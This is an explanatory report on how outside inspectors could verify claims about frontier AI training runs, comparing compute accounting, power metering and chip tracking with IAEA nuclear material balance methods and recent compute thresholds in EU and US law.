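# What outside inspectors can verify about frontier AI training runs

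## What an inspector is asked to establish, and from where

Verification of AI training means that an outside party checks a company's or state's claims about how it built an AI model: how much computation the work took, which model it produced, and whether anyone tested that model for safety. The idea comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not secretly building weapons, and the United States and Russia checked each other's missile forces under the START treaties. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been asking whether similar checks could work for the largest AI training runs. Most of what they propose does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the vast majority of the methods they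 surveyed would first need years of research and development.

An inspector would learn most by entering the data centre and examining the machines, but the people who run data centres have reasons to refuse. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also expose things unrelated to the agreement. At a missile base, those were weaknesses an enemy could exploit. In an AI data centre, they include the model itself, which a thief could copy, the methods behind it, customers' data, and the location of the chips if the military depends on them. This is why there is interest in how much an inspector can find out without going in.

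### What a frontier training run is

The model behind a chatbot or software agent is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training sets these weights, which start out random. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) is called pretraining, and it produces a model with broad knowledge that is not yet much use as an assistant.

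After pretraining, the model is trained further, now largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation at this stage goes into generating the attempts, which is nearly the same work as serving a finished model to customers. From outside, reinforcement learning may therefore look more like serving customers than like pretraining.

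The developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, mainly to avoid losing weeks of work if hardware fails. These checkpoints are the closest thing an inspector has to a series of dated samples.

The work runs on specialised chips, thousands of them or more, joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale of its day, and the usual measure of its size is the number of operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that the chips perform. For the common design of language model, a rule of thumb gives the pretraining total as

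operations ≈ 6 × (weights in use for each token) × (tokens of training text).

### A run of 100,000 chips

Suppose that a company trains one model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The H100 dates from 2022 and remains the common yardstick: an "H100-equivalent" is as much computing power as one of these chips provides. Its peak rate is about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that is usual in training. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share that a workload does achieve is its utilisation, and 40% is an ordinary figure for a large run. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so:

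100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

For the power draw, a server with eight H100s takes up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Cooling, power conversion and the rest of the building add perhaps a quarter:

100,000 chips × 1.28 kW × 1.25 ≈ 160 MW.

That is a planning figure and towards the upper end. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt per chip, which would put the same site at 100 MW. The power per chip depends heavily on how much of the server and the cooling is counted, and an inspector has to settle that before converting megawatts into chips.

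An inspector can also calculate the operations total from the model and its training data. One trillion weights in use and 52 trillion tokens of text give 6 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^13, again about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who can do both this calculation and the one from the hardware can test the company's figure without taking the company's word for either result.

By the standards of late 2026, the example run is a frontier run but probably not a record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) noted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that frontier development was already near a scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and growing. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest runs of late 2026 are likely larger than the example, but developers seldom publish their totals, so how much larger is guesswork.

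### Why laws count operations

Regulators who want to single out the most capable models can't measure what a model can do before it exists. Its developer does know in advance roughly how much computation training will take, and the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to agree to halt or limit AI development, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. Experts dispute how long any fixed compute threshold will stay meaningful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

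There is also a practical reason to focus on chips. A model needs data, algorithms and chips, and an inspector can count only the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track, and that electricity has too many other uses. Chips also come through a very narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

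The European Union and California both have a threshold in force. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. According to the guidelines, developers can predict that they will reach the threshold because a large run takes a lot of planning and an upfront allocation of chips. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

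California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, dates from September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot report pretraining alone. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the only one of the three that requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party.

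The 100,000-chip run would cross the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one on its 29th. In 90 days, about 3,200 H100s could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 32,000 could reach the Californian threshold of 10^26. The European threshold is therefore close to what Baker and colleagues mean by "large-scale" computing, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

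These laws rely on what developers report about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. In November 2026 the state proposed going further. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not law, would require independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment.

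### Two kinds of claim

The operator runs the chips and makes the claim, and the inspector checks the claim. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier, terms from computer security. An operator can be a company or, under a treaty, a government that answers for the companies on its territory. An inspector can be a government body or a third party such as an international agency.

The operator's report is called its declaration. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, it would cover the large chip clusters the operator owns and what it used them for, down to model weights, training data, code and intermediate results. Most of this would go into secure hardware, where the inspector could not read it. The hardware would run the agreed checks and return little more than a verdict.

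A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that it should contain. An operator that reports one run truthfully and keeps quiet about another has made a declaration that is correct and incomplete. Baker and colleagues build on this distinction, with a framework that they adapted from the IAEA's, and divide the inspector's job into four subgoals:

1. Establish that declared work happened as declared, so that the stated data and code really did produce the stated model.
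2. Establish that the declared work follows the rules. An operator might report a model quite honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval.
3. Establish that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Establish that there are no undeclared clusters, whether inside known data centres or at sites of their own.

If an inspector could be sure of all four, that would rule out a large-scale violation. But each check might miss a cheat, and the cheat can choose which one to face, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four. If three checks each have a 95% chance of catching a violation and the search for a hidden cluster has a 30% chance, the overall chance is about 30%. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could combine a small amount of hidden work on declared chips with a small hidden cluster, keeping each below the limit. They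 suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the limit for each subgoal at half the overall one.

The four subgoals are not equally hard because some require proving that something happened and others that something did not. Logs and checkpoints can support the claim that a run used 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and an honest operator has every reason to produce them. No document could prove that no other run took place. Harack and colleagues note that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no such simple way to show it lacks one. They add that a state can give a credible account of what one research team has been doing, but can hardly show that no other team exists.

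The 100,000 chips in the example run supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the inspector can account for 95% of the work they did, the other 5% could still include about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the European threshold. This calculation covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Even a modest share of those, gathered in one place, would be enough for the example run.

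Inspectors in other fields face the same asymmetry, and Harack and colleagues describe how they handle it. They start from declarations, which make a limited number of concrete statements that can be checked, and also look for omissions and inconsistencies. They use any input that exists in a known and finite quantity, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. The more of the world's chips an inspector can tie to known, permitted work, the smaller the largest possible secret run. Secret chip production would make this estimate unreliable, but Harack and colleagues argue that a rough upper limit would remain, because the money and skilled people a country puts into its known factories are not available for hidden ones.

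The inspector's work also depends on how much a rule requires. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector can skip or simplify some of the subgoals if a regulator only needs to establish a positive claim, such as that a certain model went through certain tests. A treaty that bans runs above a certain size requires establishing the negative claim that no such run took place, so the inspector also has to search for hidden chips.

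### Remote, boundary and on-site

Evidence also differs by where an inspector has to be to collect it. Remote observation doesn't need the operator's consent. Boundary observation takes place at the edge of the site with the operator's consent, and on-site observation needs equipment or people inside. Arms control has used all three. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under the first START treaty, each side watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. At certain facilities, inspectors were present around the clock and examined every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. There were also routine and short-notice inspections. A country can withdraw its consent, as Russia did in August 2022 when it halted on-site inspections under the successor treaty, New START.

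For AI data centres the main tools sort as follows.

| Tool | Place | What it measures | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Remote | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction work | Whether undeclared sites exist |
| Grid data from a utility | Remote | Electricity supplied to a site | Whether undeclared sites exist, and roughly how many chips a site could run |
| The released model | Remote | Its answers, and its weights if the operator publishes them | Whether it is the declared model |
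| Power meter at the site edge | Boundary | The site's total draw over time | Whether a known site did more work than its operator declared |
| Network tap at the site edge | Boundary | Data that enters and leaves | Whether the site shares a training run with other sites |
| Exported records | Boundary | Logs, checkpoints and other traces of the run | Whether the declared run produced the declared model |
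| Sensors on individual chips | On-site | The power use or data traffic of each chip | Whether declared work accounts for all that the chips did |
| Cameras | On-site | Movement and handling of equipment | Whether chips stayed where the inspector counted them |

Some of these could go in another row. Grid data counts as remote only if the utility or its regulator hands it over without asking the operator. Human sources do not fit well in a table of instruments, but whistleblowers and intelligence services work without the operator's consent, while formal staff interviews require it.

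The released model is the easiest evidence to get, but Baker and colleagues give several reasons not to expect too much of it. Tests on a public product reveal nothing about models that the operator keeps to itself. A dishonest operator might recognise the inspector's questions and give them special answers. A model's behaviour also may not show how it came about, for instance whether its safeguards were always weak or someone weakened them through later training.

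Most published proposals call for inspectors to have access to the data centre. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites and five include tamper-proof cameras. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors in the data centre, such as power meters. All three need hardware in the building. They include satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Harack and colleagues conclude that what states can observe without cooperation is not enough, by itself, to verify that others follow rules on AI development.

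An inspector who has to stay outside starts with tools that specialists regard as second-best. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Inspectors without that access need more sophisticated technology, much of it designed to get evidence out of the building without revealing secrets.

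One method is the commitment, a short code that the operator computes from a file, such as a checkpoint, and gives to the inspector early. The code does not reveal the file's contents, but a changed file would produce a different code. The inspector can therefore confirm later that the file the operator presents is the one that existed on the earlier date. The code cannot show that the file was genuine when the operator computed it.

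To examine the contents without taking them away, the inspector needs a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured. The operator loads its confidential weights, data and code onto the cluster, the inspector runs tests on them, and the cluster outputs only a very short answer, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The inspector could also use the cluster to repeat a sample of the declared training and check whether the results match. Only three of the eight proposals include this re-running, and Scher and Thiergart call the computing infrastructure it requires, which rival states would all have to trust, "a tall order".

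## Material balance accounting, and the same sum for computation

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by adding up everything a site could have done and subtracting what the operator says it did. The IAEA has checked plutonium and uranium this way for decades and calls the method material balance accounting. Several proposals for AI use the same method but count chips and operations instead of kilograms. How well it works for AI depends largely on measurement error, which is already a problem for nuclear inspectors and is proportionally much larger for computation.

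### How the IAEA closes a balance

For accounting purposes, a nuclear facility consists of one or more material balance areas, zones where the operator measures all nuclear material that enters or leaves. The operator keeps books on these movements. At the end of each period, usually about a year, it also takes stock of what is physically there. The gap between the books and the stocktaking is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

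MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, counting waste as a shipment. According to its records, 600 kg should remain. If the operator finds 597 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

The MUF of a plant that processes powders or liquids is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly off, material settles in pipes and filters, and clerks make mistakes. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. According to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA therefore combines the measurement errors of all four terms into one number, the standard deviation of the MUF, and tests whether the MUF is larger than those errors could plausibly produce.

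IAEA inspectors also measure a random sample of items themselves, and large differences from the operator's values suggest false records. But an operator can keep accurate records and remove an amount small enough to pass for measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The agency acknowledges that it is unlikely to detect this where measurements are poor or the plant handles very large amounts of material.

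The sum is also worthless unless somebody measures every term. If a plant assumes that any missing material went into the waste, its MUF will always be zero. The IAEA calls entries such as waste, discards and losses "MUF tuners" because an operator could use them to set the MUF to any value if inspectors don't verify them.

All of this statistical work concerns bulk material. When nuclear material comes in separate pieces, such as the fuel assemblies of a power reactor, inspectors can count the pieces and check their identity. In an AI data centre, the chips are separate pieces, while the computation they perform is more like bulk material flowing through a plant.

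### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

To decide how small a loss matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state could possibly make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures include material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from critical masses.

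The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For quantity, the agency wants to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of material over the whole balance period, even in small portions. For timeliness, it wants to be able to rule out, before the material could become a weapon, that somebody took a significant quantity all at once.

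The deadlines therefore depend on how long the conversion would take. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, one to three weeks if the starting material is an oxide or another compound, and one to three months if it is still inside irradiated fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are ready to use, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. A full balance is closed only about once a year, so inspectors meet the shorter deadlines by checking part of the stock on interim visits.

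### One percent of a reprocessing plant

The method is under most strain at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. The material is highly radioactive and spends much of its time as a solution in tanks and pipes, so it is hard to measure well. Take a plant that handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. An error of about 1% is what international standards expect of a plutonium balance at such a plant:

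8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The inspector cannot exclude a loss of that size. Suppose 80 kg is the standard deviation and the inspector accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The inspector must then set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, about 130 kg. If somebody removes 80 kg, the MUF will exceed the alarm level only about 26% of the time. If somebody removes 8 kg, enough for a bomb, the chance is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach about 260 kg.

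In 2005, reports that Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, could not account for 29.6 kg of plutonium caused some alarm. The authorities replied that the figure was within the accuracy expected for such a plant and that there was no evidence of a real loss. They were probably right, but 29.6 kg is nearly four significant quantities, and the material balance alone could not have shown whether the loss was real.

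Closing the balance more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect, because the same plant handles about 670 kg in a month, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. A slow theft might be no easier to detect, because an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably read slightly low in February too, and such errors add up over the year. The IAEA therefore supplements its accounting with seals, cameras and instruments that measure continuously.

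### Why count computation, and not electricity or algorithms

Accounting works for things that exist in measurable amounts and can't be used twice. An hour that a chip spends on one job is not available for another, and the total supply of hours depends on the number of chips. An algorithm has neither property. A researcher can copy a better training method without taking it from anyone, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing. The same is true of copying training data.

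Electricity is a more serious candidate for this kind of accounting. It's harder to hide than a file, and a good meter measures it more accurately than anyone can estimate a chip's utilisation. But in a national electricity balance, a training run would be too small to pick out from other uses. In the United States, power lines lose about 5% of the electricity that plants generate, or more than 20 gigawatts on average. That is more than a hundred times the power used by the 160-megawatt example.

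Even at a site known to hold AI chips, energy is an awkward unit for limiting computation, because newer chips do more operations with the same energy. A limit in megawatt-hours would therefore allow larger runs with every generation of hardware. An inspector can still use electricity consumption as evidence of what the chips did, and two of the methods below depend on it.

### The compute balance

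The compute balance compares what a set of chips could have done with what the operator declared:

unaccounted operations = chips × hours × peak rate × utilisation − declared operations.

For the example run, the inspector would need these figures:

| Quantity | Example run | Where it comes from | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | A count in the building, or sales records from the supplier | On-site, or remote |
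| Chip-hours | 216 million | The count times 90 days, checked with a power meter for each server | On-site |
| Peak rate | 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour | The manufacturer's specifications, or tests on a sample chip | Remote, or on-site |
| Utilisation | 40% | The operator's logs, compared with similar runs elsewhere | Boundary |
| Declared operations | 3.1 × 10^26 | The declaration, checked against the model's size and its training data | Boundary |

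At their peak rate, the chips could have done 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 40% utilisation they did 3.1 × 10^26, which matches the declaration and leaves none unaccounted for.

The inspector can establish the first two quantities quite well. Baker and colleagues point out that chip-hours are the unit the industry uses to bill customers, so there are many ways to check them. They suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does, so that no device needs to transmit data out of the building. Someone would also have to ensure that no unmetered power reaches the chips.

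The peak rate depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the chipmaker and the operator are from the same country, the inspector may not want to rely on the chipmaker's specifications. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips, or taking some apart and scanning them.

Utilisation is much the largest source of error. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. For a known type of training run the range is narrower, but suppose that the inspector can only place the example run between 35% and 45%:

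7.8 × 10^26 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

7.8 × 10^26 × 0.45 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

The true total could therefore be about 3.9 × 10^25 operations above or below the declared one, which is almost four training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25. The inspector would have to know the utilisation to within 1.3 percentage points to get the error below one such run.

Counting chips and hours more carefully would barely reduce the total error. If the chip count is uncertain by 1%, the hours by 2% and utilisation by 12.5%, and these errors are independent, the combined error is √(1² + 2² + 12.5²) ≈ 12.7%. The utilisation error also doesn't average out over more chips, because a wrong assumption about the workload's efficiency applies to all of them at once. If each chip had its own random error instead, the errors would largely cancel over 100,000 chips.

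The error also grows with the size of the operator, just as it grows with the throughput of a reprocessing plant. The last column here is a company that runs a million H100-equivalents for a year:

| | Reprocessing plant, one year | 100,000 chips, 90 days | One million chips, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount handled | 8,000 kg of plutonium | 3.1 × 10^26 operations | 1.3 × 10^28 operations |
| Relative error | 1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
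| Absolute error | 80 kg | 3.9 × 10^25 operations | 1.6 × 10^27 operations |
| Amount of concern | 8 kg | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Error as a multiple of that amount | 10 | 4 | 160 |

For a single site, the compute balance is better than the reprocessing plant's, despite poorer measurements. For a large company, it is far worse. Using California's threshold of 10^26 operations lowers the last figure to 16, which is still worse than the nuclear case. The comparison is rough because a significant quantity is based on the physics of bombs, whereas a compute threshold is only a rough proxy for what models can do.

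A compute rule would also need a timeliness goal. The 100,000 chips can perform 10^25 operations in less than three days, so a detection deadline of weeks would be too late if the whole site switched to forbidden work. If the operator diverted 5% of the chips, those chips would take about 58 days to reach the same total. A quarterly balance would reveal such a run only after it had finished, if at all.

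The inspector and the operator also have to agree on which activities belong in the declared total. If they don't, the balance will show a gap even if both measure perfectly. They might disagree, for example, about whether to count computation used to generate training data for another model, or experiments that the company later abandoned. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to count. It warns that companies could game a badly drawn standard, and that counting the wrong things could discourage them from managing risks responsibly. If safety testing counted towards a limit, for example, a developer near the limit would have a reason to do less of it.

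### Three ways to estimate the total

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the balance. All three need sensors close to the chips. No meter can directly measure a chip's rate of computation, and each method deals with this differently.

The simplest approach is to assume that the operator worked efficiently. The inspector counts the active chip-hours, then divides the declared operations by the number an efficient operator would get from each chip-hour. The result is the number of chip-hours the declaration explains. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate of utilisation, so that an operator can't hide computation by being more efficient than the inspector assumed.

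In the example run, if the inspector cautiously assumes 45% utilization, the declared 3.1 × 10^26 operations account for only 192 million of the 216 million chip-hours. An honest operator who achieved 40% would then seem to be hiding the other 24 million. But if the inspector assumes 40% and the operator achieves 45%, the operator could hide 24 million chip-hours, enough for 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

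To reduce the false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector estimate what efficiency is achievable in practice, and perhaps help the operator achieve it. Between rival states, such help would mean handing over technology, but Baker and colleagues think the political difficulty would be modest because training runs commonly reach around 50% efficiency already, which limits how much more they could gain.

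Another way is to measure power and convert energy into operations. The inspector records the chips' power draw P(t) from the start of the period to its end, multiplies it at each moment by the number of operations e(t) that the chips perform per unit of energy, and adds up the results:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt.

If both stay constant, the integral is a simple product. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power use about 5.4 × 10^14 joules in 90 days. At 40% utilisation they perform about 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, which again gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations. But that conversion figure already assumes the 40%, so an inspector who meters the power would still have to determine e(t) by running similar work on reference chips.

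Inferring the number of operations from power readings is difficult because a chip also uses energy to move data and loses some as leakage. When its clock runs faster, its power draw rises more steeply than its rate of computation. Number format and temperature also matter. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day as temperatures changed. Baker and colleagues think the error might be small once the inspector knows the type of workload. Without that knowledge, the same power readings may correspond to one number of operations if the chips were training a model and another if they were serving customers.

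The meter's location also matters. A meter at the site boundary measures the example site's full draw of 160 megawatts, of which the chips use only about 70. The inspector has to estimate and subtract the rest, which goes to cooling, other processors and network equipment. Measuring each chip separately avoids this, but Baker and colleagues note that it may require changing the design of the servers to fit thousands of sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

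Chips often perform more operations during training than the model's size and training data imply, because they repeat some calculations. Training software first runs text through the model (the forward pass), then works backwards through the same steps to calculate the adjustments (the backward pass). The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Engineers therefore distinguish between model operations, which count each step once, and hardware operations, which include the repeats.

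Of the six operations per weight and token in the rule of thumb, two are for the forward pass and four are for the backward pass. An operator who repeats the entire forward pass therefore performs eight. For the example run, this would raise the hardware total from 3.1 × 10^26 to 4.1 × 10^26. An inspector who measures the hardware total and credits only the model operations will find 10^26 operations unaccounted for at an honest site. But if the inspector allows for the repeats without checking that they took place, an operator who stored the results of the forward pass instead of repeating it could use those 10^26 operations for something else, and they would be enough for a run at California's threshold.

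Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would forbid repeated operations, which would close the gap but make training considerably less efficient. Serving a finished model involves no backward pass and normally nothing to repeat, so the problem largely disappears.

The remaining approach tries to recognise the work. The inspector learns what pattern of power use or data traffic a declared workload should produce, and credits the operator with the chip-hours that show this pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests such a check on the electric current that a chip draws. How well power use can distinguish training from other work is a separate question. Recognition can back up the efficiency assumption in the balance, because a trick that raises an operator's utilisation well above the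 inspector's estimate may also change the pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to imitate the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours, and they call for research into whether this is feasible.

### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, two related proposals applied this kind of bookkeeping to whole companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggested that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI.

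Lifland's main argument is that nearly every rule on AI development needs a full account of the developer's computation, including rules that don't mention computing power. Suppose a company promises to wait some months before its own staff use a new model. An auditor can check the computers the company shows, but staff could be using the model on others. Lifland therefore divides the auditor's work into two parts, checking that the visible computation matches the claimed allocation and that no other computation is hidden. These correspond closely to the correctness and the completeness of a declaration.

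*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a more detailed design a week later. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, and entries for jobs that run a finished model would include the model's name and the amount of text processed. If one job or AI agent started another, the log would link the two.

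The company would then convert all chips into H100-equivalents and sort the work into categories. The important distinction is between research that makes AI more capable and everything else, though Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define precisely. They count any work that has a capability benefit as capabilities research, even if it also serves safety. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computation for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. The rest goes to misuse filters, other research, and customer traffic that the company later trains on.

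About every two weeks, the company would publish these shares, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computation they used. If a share f of this computation is in the wrong class, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on misclassified work is 1 − (1 − f)^30, which is 96% when f is 10% and 45% when f is 2%. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the description, and the sample can't include work that was never logged.

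Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure, but nobody has tested the system yet. In the blog version of the proposal, posted a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) caution that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

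The 6% looks much better than the 12.5% above partly because the two figures measure different things. The disclosures count chip-hours rather than operations, so the sum doesn't depend on the company's utilisation. Counting chip-hours suits a rule about how a company divides its resources, but it is less useful for a threshold set in operations, because an auditor who knows exactly how many chip-hours a run took still has to multiply by an uncertain utilisation to estimate how many operations it used.

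For the 6% to hold, an auditor would need to see a great deal inside the company. The auditor needs a complete list of chips, including those that the company rents or that a partner runs on its behalf. This external computing is one of the two problems that most worry Dean and Larsen. The other is misclassification, and checking for it means reading code, datasets and conversations with the models. The auditor can't read some customers' conversations, because their contracts have the company keep no record of them. The auditor also has to compare the company's logs with measurements from the machines, because a log kept by the company is only another declaration. The company could export the logs to an auditor at the boundary, but comparing them with the machines requires on-site access.

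Idle chips, which include spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use, need particular attention because their 7% share in the example is larger than the entire claimed error. If the company calculates this share by subtracting all logged work from the total, the account will always balance, just as a nuclear plant's books do when it calculates its waste by subtraction. The auditor needs separate evidence that the chips were idle, such as their power draw.

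An error of 6% may be good enough for checking a cap on capabilities research but not for checking a ban on large training runs. Dean and Larsen want companies to shift computation away from capabilities research, and one of their cases is a cap of 15%. If the 6% means six percentage points of the company's total, the real share under that cap could be as high as 21%. That would be a breach, but still far below the 64% in the example. The error is more serious for a ban because, at a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could do about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

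### A spent chip-hour cannot be measured again

Nuclear accounting has one great advantage over these schemes because plutonium stays in existence. There are small exceptions, such as the isotope plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years, but accountants can correct for them. If the books don't balance, inspectors can ask the operator to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and weigh everything again. When a seal breaks or a camera stops working, the IAEA ultimately relies on being able to resolve the doubt by measuring the material itself.

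Measuring again does not always explain a shortfall. When an American plutonium facility's books were more than 40 kg short in 1969, workers could at least search the plant for the missing material. They flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins, but recovered less than a tenth of it.

Chip-hours cannot be stored, whether or not they are used, so the compute balance has no opening or closing inventory, only a flow of capacity and a list of uses. If the meters at the example site fail for a week, the chips can perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and no later inspection of the chips will reveal what those operations were. The work must therefore be measured as it happens, and the inspector must protect the record from then on. An inspector who arrives after the run has to rely on records that somebody else kept.

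The operator does keep some things that an inspector can examine later. The inspector can count the chips again, although tracking them between counts requires seals or cameras. If logs and checkpoints survive, the inspector can also use them to re-run some of the training. Re-running all of it would take another 216 million chip-hours, so in practice the inspector can only re-run a sample. This also tests only the work that the operator declared. If the operator used 5% of the chips for something else, there may be no checkpoints from that work for the inspector to use.

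Although chip-hours can't be stored, someone who diverts small amounts of computation can save each day's training in a checkpoint and continue from there the next day. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Someone who steals plutonium in small portions also has to keep it until there is enough for a bomb, but the plutonium remains radioactive and detectable throughout.

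## Environmental sampling and the search for undeclared data centres

A material balance covers only the sites an inspector knows about. To learn about other sites, or about past work that a state has kept quiet, nuclear inspectors take dust samples, a practice the IAEA calls environmental sampling. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can often tell from them what the work was. Computation leaves no such particles, but outsiders may notice that a large data centre uses a great deal of electricity, gives off about as much heat and takes many months to build. They can't identify the work inside from these signs as precisely as a laboratory can from uranium particles.

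### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1995 that before the Gulf War the agency had neither the political backing nor the resources to look for secret sites. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a weapons programme elsewhere while IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities.

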